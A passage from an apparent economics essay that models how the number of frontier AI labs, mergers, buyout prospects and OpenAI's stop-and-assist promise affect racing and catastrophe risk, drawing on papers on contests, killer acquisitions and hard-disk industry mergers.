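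Gan also separates the effects of the contest and the hazard externality. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, three labs would spend 0.33% of their compute on research and face a 12% risk. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1% and face a 33% risk. So labs race fast only when both the contest and the externality are present. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 39%, for an average of 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44%, so the externality then matters slightly more.

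### Spending on safety

Gan's model cannot show whether labs would choose to devote more compute to safety if there were fewer of them, because it fixes the safety share at 5%. If labs could change that share, they would move all the compute they use for customers into safety, since customers bring them nothing in this model. Gan instead calculates the effect of imposing a higher share on every lab. With 10% for safety, three labs increase capability research from 50% to 59% of their compute, and the risk falls to 67.5%. With 25% for safety, they increase research to the new limit of 75%, and the risk falls to 54%, about the same level as if one lab were removed.

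Labs therefore use some of the extra safety to go faster. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Under a common rule, by contrast, a 25% safety share brings the risk down to 4.1%. A merger agreement that promised a larger safety budget would reduce risk by less than it seemed to if the merged lab still had a rival.

The labs in the model are also identical, so it can't be used to compare a leader buying its closest rival with a merger of two weaker labs. Unlike the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the labs cannot change speed during the takeoff. When the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs choose 50% research, and at the baseline κ they race at the 95% limit. The model comes from a working paper, for which Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra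 and to write the simulations.

### When the industry's resources are fixed

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm chooses how to divide its share of the industry's fixed resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the total goes to speed.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Equal firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and each firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of its resources it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to every firm, whoever caused it. With n firms, each firm does best by spending a share of (n − 1)/(3n − 1) on speed when the others do the same.

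| Firms | Resources spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −0.14 |

When more firms compete, each has a smaller chance of winning and gains proportionally more from extra speed. With only two firms, each already wins half the time, so a little more speed improves its position less. A merger therefore moves more resources from speed to safety when few firms remain. Going from three firms to two moves 5% of the industry's resources, while going from five to four moves less than 2%.

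The example also has what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size, which here is three firms. Firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI in markets below this size and to lose in markets above it, where they race anyway. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 by racing, but a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.25, because the other three would continue with a 25% risk of disaster. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), saying that firms would suffer from a catastrophe either way, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

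*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a related model in which competition can force firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger shared catastrophe does not necessarily slow them down. If real labs are in this position, their owners might welcome a merger they would reject in an ordinary market, because having fewer competitors would reduce their expected losses.

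Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving firms more resources reduces the risk of doom once AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, and increases that risk if the market is above it. One possible reason is that extra resources bring the expected gains or losses from the race closer. A firm that expects a gain then has more to protect, while a firm that expects a loss from the race finds winning quickly more attractive.

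In the model, a merger is clearly beneficial if total resources stay the same and are divided among fewer firms. If the deal also persuades investors to put more money into every firm, the effect depends on how many firms are left. If many remain, the new money makes AGI more dangerous and could offset the benefit of having one fewer competitor. Dziuda therefore recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

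In the paper, consolidation is one of several policies that can improve welfare in some environments. The others are regulation of resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to safety should lead its rivals to slow down as well, which could leave every firm better off. This is more encouraging than Gan's baseline, in which three labs do not respond to a small act of restraint.

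### When the most reckless developer determines the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier paper by one of the same economists (Polborn, 2025), finds instead that two developers are more dangerous than three, and three are more dangerous than four. In the model, developers decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the competition that follows, but they cause a catastrophe if they pass an unknown threshold. Only the developer with the loosest restrictions therefore affects the risk.

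Any developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger, so everyone ends up at the same level. Let v be the value of winning, measured against the value of surviving, and let α be the strength of the advantage that looser restrictions bring. In Polborn's numerical example, where looser restrictions raise the risk in a straight line, the lowest risk that the developers can sustain is:

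risk = αv(N − 1) / [αv(N − 1) + N² + Nv]

With v = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 41.7% for two developers, 39.2% for three and 35.4% for four. A merger that reduces three developers to two would therefore raise the risk by 2.5 percentage points. The risk is lower with more competitors because slightly loosening precautions is less likely to decide who wins, while a developer's own loss in a catastrophe stays nearly the same. A single developer has nobody to beat and chooses a safe level of precaution. A merger thus raises the risk unless it leaves only one developer, in which case it lowers the risk.

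In Polborn's model, the advantage of rushing is proportional to (1 − 1/N) × v/(v + N), where N is the number of developers and v is Π/B. The contest term in Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab is proportional to the same expression, which is largest for two developers if v is below 1, for three if v is between 1 and 5, and for four if v is between 5 and 11. In Polborn's example v is 0.1, and in Gan's baseline it is 3. The effect of a merger on each lab's behaviour therefore depends on how much its leaders care about winning compared with surviving. If they care mostly about surviving, a merger that reduces three labs to two makes each of them more reckless.

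The models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, every lab is a separate source of danger, so removing one can lower the total danger even when the others race harder. In Polborn's, a lab that is no more reckless than its rivals adds no danger, so removing it does not reduce the danger. Gan's assumption seems to better fit accidents that could happen independently at any lab, such as the escape of a poorly secured model. Polborn's better fits a danger that appears once any AI passes a certain level of capability. Real AI development may involve both kinds of danger.

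In Polborn's model it also matters which developer disappears, because only the one that most wants to win determines how reckless everyone is. Suppose that three developers face the 39.2% risk above. One of the other two, with v = 0.05, values winning half as much as the most reckless developer, and the third values it no more than that. A merger then leaves two developers. If it replaces the most reckless developer's leaders with more careful ones, the risk falls to about 27%, but if the most reckless leaders run the merged company, the risk rises to 41.7%. Which developer disappears stops mattering when race pressure is strong enough, because at very high α every developer removes all restrictions, even if it values winning only slightly.

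Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also assume that the most advanced technology determines the risk, but their two firms decide when to stop for good. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's relative gain from advancing further. Under these assumptions, the two firms stop at the same point as a monopolist would, or later. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is also a limit on how far they go. If they find out too slowly, both may keep developing until a disaster happens. A merger into a single firm would remove this problem, but if a merger left two firms, each would still need to find out quickly when the other had stopped.

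## How the prospect of being bought changes behaviour before a deal

The prospect of a sale can slow a race by making defeat less damaging, or speed it up by attracting new labs and rewarding capability. These effects begin long before any deal and can occur even if no deal follows.

### A contest in which the winner buys the loser

In this example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides how much to spend on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A lab that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance of winning.

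If the winner keeps the whole prize, each lab spends 25. At that level, spending one more unit would raise a lab's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth only the one unit spent. Each lab wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25.

Now suppose both labs know that the winner will buy the loser for 40. The winner ends up with 60 and the loser with 40, so only 20 depends on who wins. Each lab then spends 5 and expects 50 − 5 = 45. With a prize V and a payment T, each lab spends (V − 2T)/4 and expects V/4 + T/2.

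The prospect of a sale reduces spending less if the labs doubt that the sale will happen. The winner may see no reason to pay 40 for a lab it has already beaten, and a regulator may block the purchase. If both labs think a sale has only an even chance, each spends 15, compared with 5 if they were sure of it.

The payment also lowers enmity, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use the word. A lab that receives 40 when its rival keeps 60 values the rival's safe win at two thirds of its own, so enmity falls from 1 to one third. With a lead of 0.2, this lowers the risk of disaster in their formula from 80% to 40%, even though both labs are still racing.

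### Labs founded to be sold

Suppose instead that only one lab exists and a second company is considering joining it, at a fixed cost of 30 for chips and staff. If the winner keeps everything, the newcomer expects 25 from the contest, less than its costs, so it stays out. If it can expect 40 for losing, it expects 45 from the contest and gains 15 by entering. The first lab, which had no reason to hurry, now has a rival. A payment to the loser can therefore start a race by drawing in a new competitor, even though it slows a race between two existing labs.

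The effect of a possible sale on risk depends partly on how many new teams it attracts. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula with μ = 2, two teams face an average risk of 42% at an enmity of 1 and 16% at an enmity of one third. At the lower enmity, the risk returns to 42% with seven teams. But a single team takes no risks in their model, so if the prospect of a sale turns one team into two, the average risk rises from zero to 16%.

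Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that a company can profit from entering an otherwise unprofitable market by threatening to keep prices low until the incumbent buys it. The incumbent might try to deter this by building more capacity than it needs, so that prices would collapse if anyone entered, but Rasmusen found that the extra capacity can hurt the incumbent. A likely reason is that a price war would then cost the incumbent more too, so it would pay more to end one. A leading AI lab that stockpiled chips to deter start-ups could have the same problem.

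According to Rasmusen, having several incumbents or several potential entrants can discourage companies from entering a market in order to be bought. Each incumbent would prefer that another pay to remove the newcomer, and buying one newcomer achieves little if another is waiting to enter. Frontier AI currently has several incumbents. If mergers left only one, founding a lab in order to sell it might become more attractive.

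However, more incumbents also mean more potential buyers. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, model incumbents that may buy a start-up to shut down its project. In their model, each incumbent has some reason to leave the purchase to the others, but the chance that at least one buys still rises with the number of incumbents.

A purchase can also bring a new competitor into the race. *Entry* (Rasmusen, 1999) treats buying an existing firm as another way to enter a market. If a rich company from outside the industry buys a struggling lab and gives it more chips, the number of labs stays the same but competition gets stronger.

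### When the price depends on capability

In the example so far, the loser receives 40 no matter what it has built, but real buyers usually want something of value in return. Suppose instead that the winner pays only if the loser has reached a capability threshold, which takes a certain amount of spending.

| Terms of the sale | Each lab spends | Each lab expects | A newcomer with a fixed cost of 30 |
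|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 25 | 25 | Stays out |
| Loser receives 40 | 5 | 45 | Enters |
| Loser receives 40 if it has spent at least 15 | 15 | 35 | Enters |
| Loser receives 40 if it has spent at least 30 | 30 | 20 | Stays out |

Both labs spend just enough to reach the threshold. A lab slightly below it can qualify for a payment of 40 by spending a little more, while a lab above it gains little from further spending, because only 20 still depends on who wins. A low threshold therefore preserves some of the reduction in spending that comes from expecting a sale. But with a threshold of 30, the labs spend more than they would if no one expected a sale, and both are worse off. Neither lab can do better by choosing to miss the threshold on its own, since it would then expect about 5 at best.

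If buyers judge a lab by its models' test scores, a lab below the threshold also has a reason to move researchers and chips from safety to capability until it qualifies. A promise to assist a rival that nears AGI, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, also depends on the rival's capability. Requiring the lab to pass a safety test as well would change this incentive, if the test were hard for an unsafe lab to pass.

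The price may also depend on how much the lab could harm companies that don't buy it. Norbäck, Persson and Tåg (2010) argue that private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them, restructure aggressively because this increases the eventual buyer's profits and reduces those of its competitors, both of which raise the sale price. The owners of an AI lab might likewise get a better price if several large companies each feared that one of the others would buy it.

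### A second prize in a race to AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, study a reward that a team can earn without winning the race. If a team invests x and its rivals invest y in total, its chance of inventing AGI is:

a · x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success a team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is. AGI is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c. Each team tries to maximise its chance of success without expecting to lose money.

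Only the team with the highest value of a/c − b takes part, unless several are tied. It invests exactly that amount, which leaves every other team with too small a chance of success to break even. For example, if the strongest team has a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, it invests 0.8 and succeeds 32% of the time. A team with a = 0.36 and the same b and c stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competitors will probably never be very large, and in 2018 they counted about half a dozen serious ones.

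The number of teams also depends on the strongest team's goal. If that team maximises profit instead of its chance of success, it invests less, so others can enter. In the example, the weaker team then enters and invests 0.61, while the stronger one invests 0.09.

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth 0.4 and a team's chance of earning it is at most 0.5, the strongest team raises its investment from 0.8 to 1.3. Its chance of inventing AGI rises from 32% to about 35%. (The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model.)

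The intermediate prize makes this team work harder because more research raises its chance of earning the prize. The payment of 40 made both labs in the earlier contest work less hard because the loser received it whatever it did. A start-up that expects a higher price for a better model is more like the team in Naudé and Dimitri's model than the labs in the earlier contest.

The paper is inconsistent about whether an intermediate prize would attract more teams. In its formal result, only the strongest team stays in the race even with the prize. Its policy discussion suggests that the prize could reduce the number of teams, because competing would require more investment, but its conclusion says that there would be more competitors. The paper also recommends that governments offer such prizes to encourage teams to invest in a high-quality, friendly AGI. But teams in the model choose only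 how much to invest, and none of that investment is for safety, so the model does not support the hope that extra investment would make AGI safer.

### Restraint between labs that might merge

The possibility of a merger may also make it harder for separate labs to cooperate. Hackbarth and Taub (2021) model two firms that keep prices high by threatening a price war if either cheats. If the firms can merge, they can cut a price war short, so the threat is weaker and they collude less before the merger. Hackbarth and Taub therefore argue for making mergers easier, as a way to promote competition beforehand.

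The model is about prices, but similar reasoning could apply to two labs that have slowed down on the understanding that each will start racing again if the other does. If a merger would soon end the renewed race, a lab has less to lose by cheating. The labs might then be less careful while they wait for a deal than they would be if a deal were impossible. However, a lab that expects to be bought for a good price if it loses the race has less reason to cheat, and the model does not include this effect.

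### Why a company buys a project it may not develop

Economists have long disagreed about whether an established company has more or less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose an established company earns 60 from its product, and a start-up has a project for a competing product. For simplicity, assume the project always succeeds if its owner pays to develop it. The new product would earn the start-up 50 but reduce the established company's profit to 20. If the established company owned both products, it would earn 80.

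Suppose developing a new product is worth 50 to a start-up but only 20 to an incumbent, because the product would take customers from the incumbent's existing one. If development costs 30, the start-up would go ahead but the incumbent would not. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Cunningham and colleagues trace it to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

Yet the incumbent may still want to own the project. The start-up expects to make 20 from it after paying for development, so it would sell the project for 20. If the incumbent buys and shelves the project, it keeps its profit of 60 and has 40 left after paying the start-up. If it doesn't buy, it is left with 20. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this motive in 1982. An incumbent gains more from preventing competition than a newcomer gains from entering, because one owner of both products earns more than two competitors do together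 (80 instead of 70 in this example).

In the example, these purchases, which Cunningham and colleagues call killer acquisitions, happen only if development costs between 20 and 50. Below 20, the incumbent would buy the project and finish it, and above 50, even the start-up would abandon it. An incumbent that is better at development may also continue the project, but in this example it would be more willing than the start-up to do so only if it were more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed. The incumbent has less reason to shelve a project when it has other competitors, because the new product would take customers from them as well.

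The same fear of losing a market can also make an incumbent do more research of its own. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, describes how established makers of hard disk drives were slowed by reluctance to replace their own products, but also pushed to innovate sooner by the desire to act before new competitors did. A leading AI lab may likewise hold back a new model to protect its current business, or rush it out to beat its competitors.

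### Whether mergers reduce research

Cunningham and colleagues cite models by Federico, Langus and Valletti in which companies that merge have less incentive to innovate. A small example shows one reason. Two labs can each fund a project that costs 28 and has a 50% chance of making a discovery. A lab that makes it alone earns 100, but if both make it, competition leaves each with 20. Even if the other lab goes ahead, each expects its project to earn 30, which is more than it costs, so both go ahead and there is a 75% chance of at least one discovery.

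A single owner would expect 75 − 56 = 19 from running both projects and 50 − 28 = 22 from running one. It would therefore close one, and the chance of a discovery would fall to 50%.

Denicolò and Polo object that a merger can also increase innovation by ending duplicate research. In the example, both labs make the same discovery a quarter of the time, so one has wasted its money. Suppose a single owner could combine the two teams on one project that costs 56 and succeeds 85% of the time. Its expected profit would be 85 − 56 = 29, so it would choose this project, and the discovery would be more likely than before the merger.

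The objection matters for AI because competing labs spend heavily on training similar models. If a merged lab put the chips it saved into a larger training run, research might speed up.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues mention two studies in which mergers reduced innovation and one in which companies innovated more after a multinational bought them.

### Drug projects that ended after a purchase

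The pharmaceutical industry provides the most detailed evidence on what buyers do with a competitor's research. Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects changed hands when another company bought the developer. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way.

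After the purchase, these overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other acquired projects to show any development activity in a given year. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately and never resumed, rather than from projects that slowed down. As the theory predicts, the effect was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, and it was not statistically significant in markets with many.

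One of the paper's examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for a rare and serious form of epilepsy in infants. In 2013, it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. Buyers might have been keeping the best of several projects, but the effect was at least as large when the company they bought had only one. Buyers might also have wanted the researchers, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. There is also no evidence that the overlapping projects were already failing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or roughly 46 to 63 a year.

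Companies also bought overlapping projects unusually often at prices just below the threshold for notifying the American competition authorities. They therefore adjusted their deals to the threshold, much as the labs in the earlier contest adjust their spending.

The study does not show whether killer acquisitions reduce research overall. The prospect of a sale may lead people to start drug projects they otherwise wouldn't, and to choose projects that threaten a potential buyer. AI buyers may also have different motives. Many of their acquisitions are hiring deals, in which much of the price is for the researchers, so the research is more likely to continue.

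### Mergers among hard-disk makers

The hard-disk industry shrank from about a dozen companies to three in twenty years. Three deals in 2011 and 2012 took it from five competitors to three, according to Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi. Reggie Murray, who founded the disk maker Ministor, said, "Most mergers were to kill competitors, because it's cheaper to buy them."

Murray was speaking to the economists Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake, who built a model of the industry. Companies in the model take turns, in random order, to upgrade their factories, propose a merger, leave the market or do nothing. Igami and Uetake estimated the costs of these choices from data on prices, market shares and mergers between 1996 and 2016. They then simulated what would have happened under different merger rules. Igami and Uetake (2019), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, report these averages, in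 which an innovation is a costly upgrade that makes a company more productive:

| Fewest companies a merger may leave | Average number of companies | Mergers | Innovations | New entrants | Companies that close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 6.08 | 45.45 | 0.10 | 6.22 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 4.87 | 47.84 | 0.05 | 7.06 |
| 3 (close to actual policy) | 6.24 | 4.15 | 48.79 | 0.03 | 7.65 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 2.66 | 50.48 | 0.02 | 9.03 |

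Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly makes entry about three times as common as under the actual policy, as Rasmusen's theory suggests, but entry remains extremely rare. Allowing these mergers also reduces the number of innovations by about 7%. In an earlier draft, *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2016) found that a company's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three. Beyond three, it may rise, stay level or fall, depending on the company and the period. They attribute the steep rise to companies wanting to act before a competitor does, as in Gilbert and Newbery's theory.

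*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) concludes that blocking mergers once three or fewer companies remain is about right. A stricter rule preserves competition, but it also makes companies less valuable because their owners can no longer count on selling them. The owners then have less reason to invest and stay in business.

These results are a poor guide to how many people would found AI labs in the hope of selling them. Entry into the hard-disk industry had almost stopped by 1996, and the market was mature and later declined. A growing industry may respond differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Hollenbeck in which companies can enter, leave, merge and invest in quality. Allowing mergers substantially increased long-run innovation in that simulation, whereas it reduced innovation in the hard-disk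 model.

Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft also simulates a regulator that can surprise the industry. The best policy for social welfare in the simulations was to promise to allow every merger, which encourages early investment, and then to block mergers once only three companies were left. A regulator that wanted to slow an AI race might do the reverse by announcing strict rules, so that fewer people founded labs to sell them, and later approving a merger that reduced race pressure. This would probably work only once, because investors would then expect further exceptions.

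### Why slower research may not be safer

Competition authorities usually see reduced research as one of the harms of a merger. People who want consolidation to slow an AI race see it as the main benefit, so evidence against mergers in the drug industry could support a merger between frontier labs. But the effect may be small. If AI labs responded as the hard-disk makers in Igami and Uetake's model do, even mergers to monopoly would prevent only about one innovation in fourteen.

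A buyer also decides which research to stop based on its own profits. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, buyers closed projects that competed with their own drugs. An AI company with the same motive would close a rival's chatbot or coding assistant, since those take its customers. It would have less reason to close a dangerous project that opened up a new market, such as a system that does AI research by itself. It might also decide it did not need two safety teams, although the second could have found problems the first missed.

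Having fewer safety researchers would make any delay less useful. In Gan's baseline, the safety research done in an extra month removes about four times as much hazard as the longer exposure adds. If a merged lab cut its safety work so much that the extra month brought less than about a quarter of the usual benefit, the delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

Researchers who leave after a merger can also continue the work elsewhere. If AI researchers behaved like the inventors in the drug study, more than three quarters would not end up working for the buyer. Some might join a competitor or start a new lab, which would be easier to finance because investors would expect someone to eventually buy it too.

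## Promises to stop competing when a rival nears the goal

A lab that expects a payment for losing has less reason to compete to be first. A lab could also promise to stop competing, without payment, if a careful rival gets close to AGI first. OpenAI made this promise in its 2018 Charter, in what is known as the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, but its newer principles omit the promise, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

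### What OpenAI promised

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates OpenAI's Charter to April 2018 and reports finding the same text in a copy from March 2019. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing only if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

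This wording gives OpenAI a lot of freedom. The trigger is only an example, so OpenAI could insist on a stricter one. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so it can race at full speed until it stops. A project with an even chance of building AGI within two years also has an even chance of failing to, and the Charter has no rule on whether OpenAI could then start competing again.

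Such a promise still has advantages. If the follower stops, the leader usually has a longer lead and can take more care. Nobody has to agree on a price or raise money to buy a company, and labs can make the promise years ahead, before they know which of them it will favour. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

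### How the promise fared as OpenAI grew

*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on how Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI threatened the clause. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top. Altman agreed to keep the clause. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger, which could have stopped OpenAI from joining the project it was supposed to help. According to the article, Altman denied that the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this.

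OpenAI's for-profit company at first had a legal reason to take the Charter seriously. Its operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California agreed not to object on terms set out in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The new company must publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, quotes a lawyer for Delaware's attorney general in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The lawyer called the Charter one of the key concessions, and the group considers this a renewed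 commitment to stop competing and assist.

### Whether the promise still stands

Six months later, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He does not mention the Charter or the promise. His closest statement to the promise is that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could collaborate in this way without giving up its own project.

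Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the documents do not fully support this. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on 24 June 2026, with the clause unchanged, and Tech Trenches, a blog, found the Charter's definition of AGI still there in September. The agreement with California also continues, since it ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore still publishes the promise, but no longer includes it among the principles it emphasises. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

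Altman promises to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, yet he gives no reason for leaving out the clause. His other statements suggest one. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that no one should have. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future with widely distributed power as safer, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues that competition helps prevent concentration of power. Someone who believes this has a principled reason to oppose putting two labs' resources behind one project, though the belief is also convenient for a company that does not want to stop competing.

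### Who decides that a rival is close enough

The Charter doesn't specify who judges whether the trigger applies, so OpenAI decides for itself. Farrow and Marantz suggest that the trigger arguably applied in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". If AGI was that close, some project probably had an even chance of building it within two years.

The clause applies only if another project is likely to build AGI before OpenAI does. Altman's post was about the whole field, and OpenAI could have replied that it was ahead. When several labs are close together, each can claim to be ahead. Independent rankings don't settle which lab is closest to AGI, because they compare current models, and a lab can be behind on those but ahead in the research that matters most for AGI.

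A dispute over the meaning of AGI could also delay the decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches, but also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That description is hard to reconcile with a promise that depends on estimating when AGI will arrive.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a more precise trigger. Under their 2019 agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison traces how the test changed. A later agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, the companies announced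 that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on its technological progress. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI provision has ended. The companies had agreed on an outside judge, but they dropped the arrangement before the panel had confirmed any declaration.

### Who decides that a rival is safe enough

OpenAI also judges whether a rival shares its values and is "safety-conscious". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Several rivals might qualify if "safety-conscious" means making a serious effort to find a way to control AGI, but none qualifies if it means already having a proven one.

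Outsiders could make this judgement more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These groups could compare two labs if both let them in. But OpenAI did not hire them to do that, and an assessor whose report could end a company would face far more pressure than one who recommends improvements.

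Personal history also matters. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, but its founders, Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, parted on bad terms with OpenAI's leaders. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that OpenAI's board did propose a merger to Anthropic in November 2023, but only after firing Altman.

### What stopping and assisting would involve

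Stopping and assisting can affect safety differently. If OpenAI only stopped, the leader would gain time. If OpenAI also handed over its chips and best researchers, the leader could use them to move faster, and dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner. The Charter does not limit the help to safety work. A safer agreement might offer safety researchers and testing but not allow OpenAI's chips to be used for capability research.

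The clause also does not specify what OpenAI would hand over. Researchers can refuse to work for a former rival. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI would need written approval from its nonprofit to sell a large part of the business, and the nonprofit would have to give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Negotiating all this could take months, a long time if the rival may be less than two years from AGI.

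### Why the follower may break the promise

An example with invented numbers shows why labs might welcome such a promise in advance and regret it later. Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of winning a race and a follower has 30%. If both keep racing, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If the follower stops and assists, the leader is sure to win and can take more care, so the risk falls to 10%. Payoffs follow Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity (e) set at 0.8, so a lab values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.2.

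| | Leader expects | Follower expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep racing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Follower stops and assists | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Follower stops and assists, and the leader pays it 0.2 after a safe win | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Suppose each lab is equally likely to end up as the leader. If both keep a promise to stop and assist, each expects 0.54 instead of 0.42. But once a lab learns that it is behind, it expects 0.13 less from keeping the promise than from breaking it.

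OpenAI's promise was also one-sided. A lab that promises alone stops competing when it is behind but gets no help when it is ahead. Its expected payoff is then 0.36, less than if it had promised nothing, while its rival's is 0.60. A lab that cares mostly about its own success therefore has little reason to promise first.

More generally, let p be the follower's chance of winning if it continues, r the risk of disaster if both race, and a the risk if it assists. A follower that considers only these payoffs keeps its promise if:

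p < [(1 − e)/e] × [(r − a)/(1 − r)]

With r at 30% and a at 10%, this gives:

| Follower's enmity | It keeps the promise if its chance of winning is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Anything |
| 0.4 | Below 43% |
| 0.6 | Below 19% |
| 0.8 | Below 7% |
| 1 | Zero |

A lab that is far behind has little to lose by keeping its promise, but its withdrawal would probably reduce the risk less than the example assumes. A close follower's withdrawal would help most, but that lab also has the most to lose by stopping. Low enmity resolves this conflict, because a follower that mainly wants AGI to go well and trusts the leader would stop even with a good chance of winning.

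A follower that wants to continue can avoid openly breaking its promise by deciding that the rival has only a 45% chance of success, that the rival's safety work is inadequate, or that the follower itself is ahead. Its leaders may sincerely believe this, since people who have spent years trying to win are bad at judging whether they have lost. An outside judge would help only if the labs agreed on one before they knew who was ahead.

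### When the leader would claim to be close

If a lab promises to stop competing once it believes a rival is close to AGI, its rivals gain by exaggerating their progress, whether or not they are close. The lab therefore has good reason to demand proof. To provide it, a rival might have to show its unreleased models to a lab that could still decide to keep competing.

If the leader doubts that the promise is genuine, it may hide its progress rather than invoke the promise. Announcing that AGI is near could lead the follower to race harder instead of stopping, and would alert other labs that have promised nothing. In the example, the leader's payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.90 if it announces its progress and the follower keeps its word. If the payoff would fall to 0.40 when the follower races harder instead, announcing is worthwhile only if the follower is at least 27% likely to stop.

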